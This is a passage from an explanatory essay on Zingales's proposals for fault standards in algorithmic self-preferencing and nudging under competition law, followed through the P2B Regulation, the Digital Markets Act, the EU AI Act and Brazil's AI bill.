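A competitor or authority would first have to show that the algorithm treated businesses differently. The company would then have to justify the difference, and could rely on the presumption if it had followed industry due diligence. This works for a case like Google Shopping, but less well for a uniform rule that hurts rivals, because the complainant may be unable to show any difference in treatment.

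Zingales bases this structure on the work of Stacey Dogan, an American legal scholar who distinguished four ways for the law to approach design choices:

1. Accept any design that improves the product.
2. Apply a test of economic rationality, such as whether the design would have made sense without excluding rivals.
3. Weigh the costs and benefits of the design.
4. Treat evidence of subjective intent as enough to make the design anticompetitive.

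According to Zingales, Dogan wants courts to be willing to examine the relative effects of different parts of a product change, without rigid benchmarks. Zingales takes this as strong support for keeping intent in the test. But comparing effects is closer to weighing harms and benefits than to looking for intent. Dogan's view fits the shifting burden of proof better, since a company that must justify a difference has to explain what each part of the change achieved.

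### A worked example

In an invented example, a dominant marketplace sells its own products alongside those of independent sellers. It changes its ranking, and the sellers that compete with it lose 40% of their traffic. An authority has shown that the change favoured the marketplace's own products and was capable of driving competitors out, so only fault is in dispute. In case A, the marketplace's tests had predicted the loss. In case B, it ran no tests. In case C, it tested carefully and the tests predicted no loss.

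| Case | Negligence | Qualified intent | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tests predicted the loss | Yes, and the company knew | Probably | Lost, because the company knew |
| B: no tests | Yes, if a reasonable marketplace would have tested | Only if failing to test was reckless | Unavailable |
| C: tests predicted no loss | No, at launch | No, at launch | Available until the harm is apparent |

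The facts of Case A do not quite establish qualified intent on their own. The tests predicted a loss of traffic, which is not the same as the exclusion of competitors. The authority would also have to show that the marketplace knew or recklessly disregarded what such a loss would do to the sellers, and that exclusion was more likely than not.

In case B, the marketplace cannot use the safe harbour, but this alone does not make it liable. The authority still has to prove whatever fault the law requires.

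In case C, the marketplace learns about the harm after the launch, once it sees the traffic figures or a seller sends it a well-documented complaint. If it then leaves the ranking alone, it is soon in much the same position as the marketplace in case A.

Case C is also where the proposals differ most from the usual view that an abuse does not require fault. On that view, the authority could find an abuse and order the marketplace to change its ranking, but could not impose a fine. Under the safe harbour, the independent body could order the same change without finding an abuse. The sellers would lose most from this, because without an infringement they could not claim damages under competition law.

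### Does the test reward companies that do not test?

Under the qualified intent test alone, the marketplace in case B may fare better than the one in case A, although the marketplace in case B took less care. A company that suspects its new ranking will hurt competitors would then have a reason not to find out whether it does. Zingales sees a similar problem in the rules for hosts, who may avoid voluntary moderation because they fear gaining knowledge of illegal material. His remedy is to make testing a condition of the safe harbour.

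The proposals give a company that expects clean results a good reason to test. They give much less reason to a company that expects bad results, because testing would create evidence against it and the safe harbour would protect it only if it then changed its plans. Complaints from competitors reduce the advantage of not knowing, but only after the harm has begun.

The outcome depends heavily on the meaning of "reckless disregard", which Zingales does not define. An authority could reasonably treat deliberate ignorance as reckless, for example if the marketplace in case B measured how the new ranking would affect its own sales but chose not to measure the effect on competing sellers. Under this definition, qualified intent would excuse companies that never thought about the risk but not those that deliberately avoided investigating it.

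### Where negligence fits

Zingales calls his safe harbour "negligence-based". This is puzzling if negligence alone no longer leads to liability, because a company that was only careless would not need one. There are two ways to make sense of the label.

The first reading is that qualified intent is the fault standard for all algorithmic self-preferencing. The best evidence for this is Zingales's statement that the standard "moves" from negligence to reckless disregard. The safe harbour would still be useful, since a company could show in advance that it was not reckless and avoid a long dispute about its state of mind.

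Alternatively, qualified intent may apply only when an authority relies on the company's subjective state of mind. Negligence would then remain a separate basis for liability, and the safe harbour would define the care a company must take to avoid it. The article's abstract supports this reading because it restricts the test to the use of a defendant's subjective state of mind. The conclusion also supports it, since Zingales presents the test there as a remedy for evidence of intent unconnected to likely effects, and the safe harbour as a way to identify the missing standard of care.

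The alternative reading fits the article better overall, though the sentence about moving the standard is hard to reconcile with it. It is also better policy, because the marketplace in case B could be liable for negligence, so a company would gain little from staying ignorant. However, designers who make honest mistakes would have to rely on the safe harbour for protection, and would therefore have to pay for the testing.

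The same choice affects whether "more likely than not" fits the case law. Zingales says this condition largely rationalises existing judgments. But the EU courts accept potential effects, and conduct can be capable of excluding competitors even if it will probably fail. Even Intel, the judgment he uses as his model, was less strict, since the Court treated the capability of producing an immediate effect as sufficient. If every algorithmic case had to satisfy qualified intent, the condition would raise the threshold well above current law.

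The condition is easier to defend if the test applies only to evidence of subjective intent. A hostile email can persuade an authority that ambiguous conduct is harmful, so it makes sense to require firmer proof of likely harm before the authority relies on such evidence. The condition would still be stricter than the AKZO rule on predatory pricing, under which prices between average variable cost and average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

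### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

While Zingales was writing, the EU was preparing a law with some of the same elements. He noted that the draft law would require platforms to explain removals and demotions and to provide alternative dispute resolution. The EU adopted it in June 2019 as Regulation 2019/1150, the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, and it has applied since July 2020. It covers platforms whether or not they are dominant.

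Under the regulation, platforms must state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any way they treat their own offers differently from those of other businesses. All platforms except small ones must run an internal complaints system and name mediators they are willing to work with.

This resembles notice and explanation, but it is weaker because platforms do not have to test their algorithms for bias and mediators cannot impose a result. In the invented example, the sellers could complain and ask for mediation in all three cases, but no mediator could order the marketplace to restore their ranking. Search engines have to disclose their ranking parameters, but the duties on complaints and mediation do not apply to them, so Google's rivals in comparison shopping would have had no access to a mediator under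 the regulation. Complying with the regulation also does not give a platform immunity from Article 102.

According to *P2B Regulation has teeth*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, authorities hardly used the regulation for most of its existence, until two cases revived it. In November 2025 the Italian regulator AGCOM ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace, to change its terms. Booking amended its terms in January 2026, as a deadline set by the French regulator expired.

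By then the European Commission had proposed to repeal most of the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would simplify EU digital law. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's reason is that the Digital Services Act has made much of the regulation redundant. Member states wanted to keep more of it. In June 2026 the Council presidency explained that its compromise would leave some provisions in force and have them reviewed every three years (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

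The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position. The P2B Regulation therefore remains in force for now. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, which relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines.

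### Other approaches to fault

Other writers share Zingales's concern with nudging but put less weight on intent. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Introducing nudging algorithms* (2020) also reads Google Shopping as a case about nudging, and describes nudging as a more important problem for competition authorities than pricing algorithms. Day and Stemler (2020) argue that digital manipulation should often count as anticompetitive because it erodes users' ability to act rationally, which lets platforms build market power without competing on the merits. An authority taking this approach would focus on the effect on users rather than the company's state of mind, but would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which antitrust law has usually treated as part of competition. This may be no easier than distinguishing negligence from recklessness.

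In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) discusses collusion through pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an express agreement between the companies. Sethi argues that this can be an unlawful agreement even without shared intent, if a "demonstrably inefficient and practicably remediable mechanism" makes the coordination possible. The argument is about agreements, but a similar idea could work for rankings. An authority would ask whether the marketplace could have corrected the ranking at reasonable cost, and would not need to know what its managers had foreseen. The marketplace in case B would then gain nothing from having run no tests, and the one in case C would have to correct its ranking if practicable, however careful its tests had been.

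## From 2021: his submissions in Britain and Brazil, and the rules adopted since

Zingales later submitted his proposals to two public bodies. The first was the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had asked for comments on its research paper *Algorithms* (2021). He sent his *Response to CMA Consultation on competition, algorithms and consumer harm* (2021) on 16 March 2021, the last day of the consultation. He wrote as a professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro and disclosed that he also ran a UK consultancy advising clients on competition and platform regulation. He did not name the clients, so readers cannot tell whether his proposals would have helped any of them.

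In June 2022 he emailed a similar text in Portuguese to a commission of jurists preparing an AI law for the Brazilian Senate. He attached the 2019 article and *Aceitabilidade do nudging* (2022), a paper he wrote with Erica Bakonyi, another researcher at FGV.

Both submissions repeat his criticism of the Google Shopping decision. That criticism needed updating by June 2022, because the General Court had ruled on the case seven months earlier, but the Brazilian submission does not mention the judgment.

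### Due diligence and reruns

In both texts, Zingales says that intent is already interpreted broadly enough in antitrust law to include "the failure to undertake due diligence". He concludes that regulators can publish clear benchmarks to make companies check their own algorithms. A company that ignored them would then have the necessary intent.

This is too confident as a statement of current law, given his own doubts in 2019 about whether the AstraZeneca judgment covered negligence.

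The claim helps to explain the 2019 article, which left unclear whether "reckless disregard" was meant to replace negligence altogether. Neither submission uses that phrase or the name "qualified intent". In both, Zingales asks when an authority can link an algorithm's actions to "negligence in design and control", which suggests that he still regarded negligence as a separate basis for liability. He also still wants evidence about a company's state of mind to be tied to a likelihood of anticompetitive effects.

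The main new idea is a method of proof that addresses a dominant platform's superior foresight. Zingales suggests giving the authority confidential access to the platform's data. The authority would then rerun the platform's process for designing its algorithm, to test whether the platform could reasonably have predicted the harm from the information it had.

This would improve on the 2019 proposals in case B of the earlier example, where the marketplace ran no tests. A rerun would reveal what a test would have shown, so the marketplace would gain less from not testing.

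Zingales calls this a subjective standard, and explains in the Brazilian text that it concerns the particular company, not the average person. But a rerun can only show what a reasonable firm with the same data would have foreseen, not what the managers actually knew. That is a better-informed version of objective intent. It may be the more useful standard anyway, because platforms that know more have to foresee more, and proof does not depend on finding an incriminating email.

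Reruns would not always be possible. According to the CMA's summary of responses, also titled *Algorithms* (2021), some respondents pointed out that firms often do not keep a model's training data, or never produce a final trained version. Others worried about privacy and trade secrets. An authority might then have to rely on design documents and interviews with technical staff, both of which respondents suggested.

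The CMA received 35 responses and lists Zingales among the respondents. Its summary is very close to his wording on benchmarks as a minimum level of self-policing and on holding developers "accountable, if not liable" for their choices. The CMA reports both points as respondents' views and does not adopt them. The summary leaves out his safe harbour and the notice and explanation procedure.

### Nudging as a way around the rules

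The second half of each submission covers nudging in general, not only self-preferencing in search results. EU law restricts tying, in which a dominant company supplies one product only together with another, and exclusive dealing, in which it commits customers to buying only from it. In both cases, an authority can usually identify a condition, a contract or a payment.

A nudge can have the same effect without any of these. If a company knows that most people keep the default option, it can make its own service the default. Competitors then lose much the same customers as they would under an exclusive contract, but each customer has chosen freely. Zingales doubts that competition law, as it stood, could deal with such practices.

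He gives three examples of how authorities have dealt with nudges:

- **Microsoft.** In 2004 the European Commission objected that Windows came with Microsoft's Media Player, which users could not uninstall, although they could add a competing player. It feared that content providers and developers would favour the player that everybody had until the whole market tipped towards it, and thought an authority had to act before then. A second case, about Microsoft's web browser, ended in 2009 with commitments from the company.
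- **Google Android.** In 2018 the European Commission objected to Google's efforts to have phone makers and mobile operators pre-install its search and browser apps, because users are likely to stick with the apps they find on a phone.
- **WhatsApp.** In August 2016 WhatsApp showed its users a full-screen notice of new terms, with only an option to accept them all. Users who clicked through to read more discovered that they could refuse to share data with Facebook. WhatsApp also warned that anyone who had not accepted within 30 days would lose the service. The Italian competition authority found this unfair and aggressive, but used its consumer protection powers.

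The first two examples are weaker support than they seem, because the European Commission could rely on a technical or contractual restriction as well as the nudge. Microsoft's users could not remove the player, and Google had agreements with manufacturers. The WhatsApp case is closer to a pure nudge, but it was not decided under competition law. Google Shopping is now the best example, because the EU courts upheld a finding of abuse based entirely on ranking and display, even though users remained free to go elsewhere. The gap Zingales described in 2021 is therefore narrower today, at least where rivals depend on a platform for traffic.

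Zingales also suggested that a breach of consumer or data protection law could help show that a dominant company is not competing on the merits, and he called for the different authorities to cooperate. The Court of Justice accepted much of this in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that a competition authority may find a breach of data protection law while examining an abuse, as long as it cooperates with data protection regulators.

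### Common biases and hypernudging

All of these nudges exploit biases that most people share, such as inertia. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudging" for a different practice, in which an algorithm uses large amounts of personal data to adjust the choices each person sees in real time. For example, a shop that puts its own brand first for everyone is nudging, but it would be hypernudging if it worked out when a particular customer was tired and likely to overspend, and changed the page accordingly.

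Zingales leaves hypernudging out of his competition analysis because it raises different concerns, mostly about data and consumer protection. Fault can also be harder to establish for hypernudging. A company can foresee from general knowledge that people will click on the top result, but a personalised system may detect weaknesses in individual users that nobody at the company knows about. An authority would also find it much harder to reconstruct what each user saw.

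### Three criteria for an acceptable nudge

Zingales does not want to ban nudges, because many save people time and effort. He offers three criteria for distinguishing acceptable persuasion from manipulation. He and Bakonyi credit them to the economist Richard Thaler.

- **It is transparent and not misleading.** The more a nudge takes the place of deliberate choice, the more conspicuous the notice must be, and an announcement made beforehand is not enough. If ordinary users could not make sense of the disclosure, a board of experts might have to approve the nudge and monitor it.
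- **It is as easy as possible to opt out of.** This is not a strict requirement. A nudge that takes several steps to undo may still be mostly good for consumers, in which case Zingales sees no ground for antitrust action, though consumer law might apply.
- **It increases welfare.** Antitrust law looks at the overall effect on consumers in the relevant market, not just at the people who were nudged.

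Under the third criterion, an authority can condemn a nudge even if the people it targets like it. Suppose a marketplace steers buyers towards its own cheap batteries. Those buyers save money, but if competing sellers leave and prices rise, consumers in the market as a whole may lose. The authority would have to predict that loss, which is much harder to measure than the buyers' savings.

None of the three criteria depends on what the company knew or wanted, so an authority could apply them to the marketplace without reading internal emails. They therefore help to decide whether a nudge is harmful, but not who should be liable for it, which was the subject of the 2019 article.

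Zingales also does not say how much weight each criterion should have, because he thinks that depends on the context. He asks whether competition law should object to a nudge that makes consumers better off but is hidden or hard to undo. That depends on whether antitrust law exists mainly to protect consumer sovereignty, people's power to decide what they want and get it at a reasonable price. If it does, secrecy and a difficult opt-out count against a company even when prices fall, but if antitrust is mainly about economic welfare, they are matters for consumer law. He leaves the question open, saying the answer depends on the economic, social and political environment.

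### Consumer and data protection in Brazil

The paper with Bakonyi, which appeared in a Brazilian law journal in October 2022, covers the other two areas of law. Brazil's Consumer Protection Code bans taking advantage of a consumer's weakness or ignorance to sell a product, so it can already apply to some nudges. But Zingales and Bakonyi consider it inadequate, mainly because it applies only after a nudge has been used. A company does not have to assess a nudge in advance or keep records of how it works, and outsiders can rarely prove its effects without the company's studies. The code also generally does not protect businesses, or people nudged for political or other non-commercial reasons.

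Zingales and Bakonyi find better tools in the Brazilian data protection law, the LGPD. A company needs a legal ground to process personal data, and one such ground is its own "legitimate interest". They would allow a company to rely on this ground for nudging only if the nudge benefits the person concerned, is transparent, and offers an opt-out that becomes easier as the nudge becomes more intrusive. These are the same three criteria, except that the benefit must go to the person whose data the company uses rather than to consumers across the market, so a nudge could satisfy one law but not the other.

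One of their examples is a pharmaceutical company that uses medical data to profile a man who is in debt, then texts him attractively priced offers that suit his needs. They expect such a nudge to be very effective, even on people who would normally resist. They argue that because health data is sensitive, the company could not rely on legitimate interest and would need his consent.

The paper also reviews three American bills on online manipulation, none of which became law. One, the DETOUR Act of 2019, would have let professional associations define which designs were safe from enforcement. Zingales and Bakonyi warn that industry could easily capture such a system. The same objection partly applies to Zingales's own safe harbour, because it relies on industry due diligence.

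They preferred the Social Media NUDGE Act of 2022, which would have had the American national academies study which interventions work. In his submission to the Senate, Zingales therefore recommended basing regulatory standards on evidence about consumers' actual biases.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in September 2022. It imposes fixed obligations on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. The Commission does not have to prove dominance, harm to competition or intent.

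A gatekeeper can break the rule without fault, but under Article 30 the European Commission can fine it only if it acted intentionally or negligently. If a self-learning system started to favour its owner and nobody had been careless, the gatekeeper would still have to correct the ranking but would not have to pay a fine. This matches the usual view of Article 102 rather than Zingales's.

The first major test again concerned Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings 18 days later. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July 2026, the Commission found that Google Search favoured Alphabet's own services for comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. It ordered Alphabet to stop and fined the company, so it must have found that Alphabet was at least negligent.

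Google has to pay a total of €890m, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). Davison (2026) explains in *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* that this covers two decisions. The other decision concerned restrictions that prevented businesses from directing consumers to other, often cheaper, ways to buy.

The proceedings on Google Search took about 28 months, compared with more than six and a half years from opening to decision in Google Shopping. The DMA therefore partly meets Zingales's concern about slow enforcement, but it does little to address his concern about certainty. Alphabet maintained in 2025 that the measures it had introduced a year earlier were sufficient, and the European Commission disagreed. Article 6(5) also sets no minimum level of favouring, so his main objection to the Google Shopping decision applies even more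 strongly to that article.

The DMA does not include his safe harbour. A gatekeeper must report on how it complies and can ask the European Commission to discuss whether its planned measures would be effective, but neither step gives it immunity. A competitor can complain to the authorities but has no right to an explanation followed by a binding decision from an independent body.

On nudging, the DMA is closer to what he wanted. Article 13 forbids gatekeepers from using behavioural techniques or interface design to undermine their obligations. This addresses his fear that companies would get around the rules by offering an appearance of choice, but it covers only the obligations in the DMA.

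### The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, and the ban remains in force in December 2026. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

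This wording does not make the role of intent entirely clear. "Purposefully" suggests somebody must have meant to manipulate, while "or the effect" suggests the result can be enough. According to the preamble, the company does not have to intend significant harm, and nobody should assume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause was outside the system and the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled it. Zingales had proposed similar limits of foreseeability and control for antitrust, but such limits are common in law and there is no evidence that he influenced the text.

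The ban would rarely apply to the nudges in his 2019 article. Google's shopping box was visible, and it probably did not significantly harm the individual users who clicked on it, even if it harmed competition. The ban is more likely to cover hypernudging, especially when a system exploits users' personal weaknesses in ways they cannot see.

### Brazil's AI bill

The commission of jurists to which Zingales wrote delivered its draft in December 2022, and the draft became bill PL 2338/2023. The bill originally banned subliminal techniques with the objective or effect of inducing people to behave in ways that endanger their health or safety. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 instead bans systems whose purpose is to induce harmful behaviour or exploit vulnerabilities. This makes intent more important than in the EU's ban, so the Senate's version might not cover a system that learned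 to manipulate people without anyone intending it to.

The Senate's version would also give people affected by high-risk systems the right to receive an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it. Zingales and Bakonyi had criticised the LGPD for lacking rights to human intervention and to contest automated decisions. But many others wanted the same rights, and European law already had them, so the similarity is not evidence that the drafters followed the submission. The bill does not create Zingales's antitrust safe harbour.

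The bill's wording may still change. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said that the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted by early December 2026, so the bill is not yet law.
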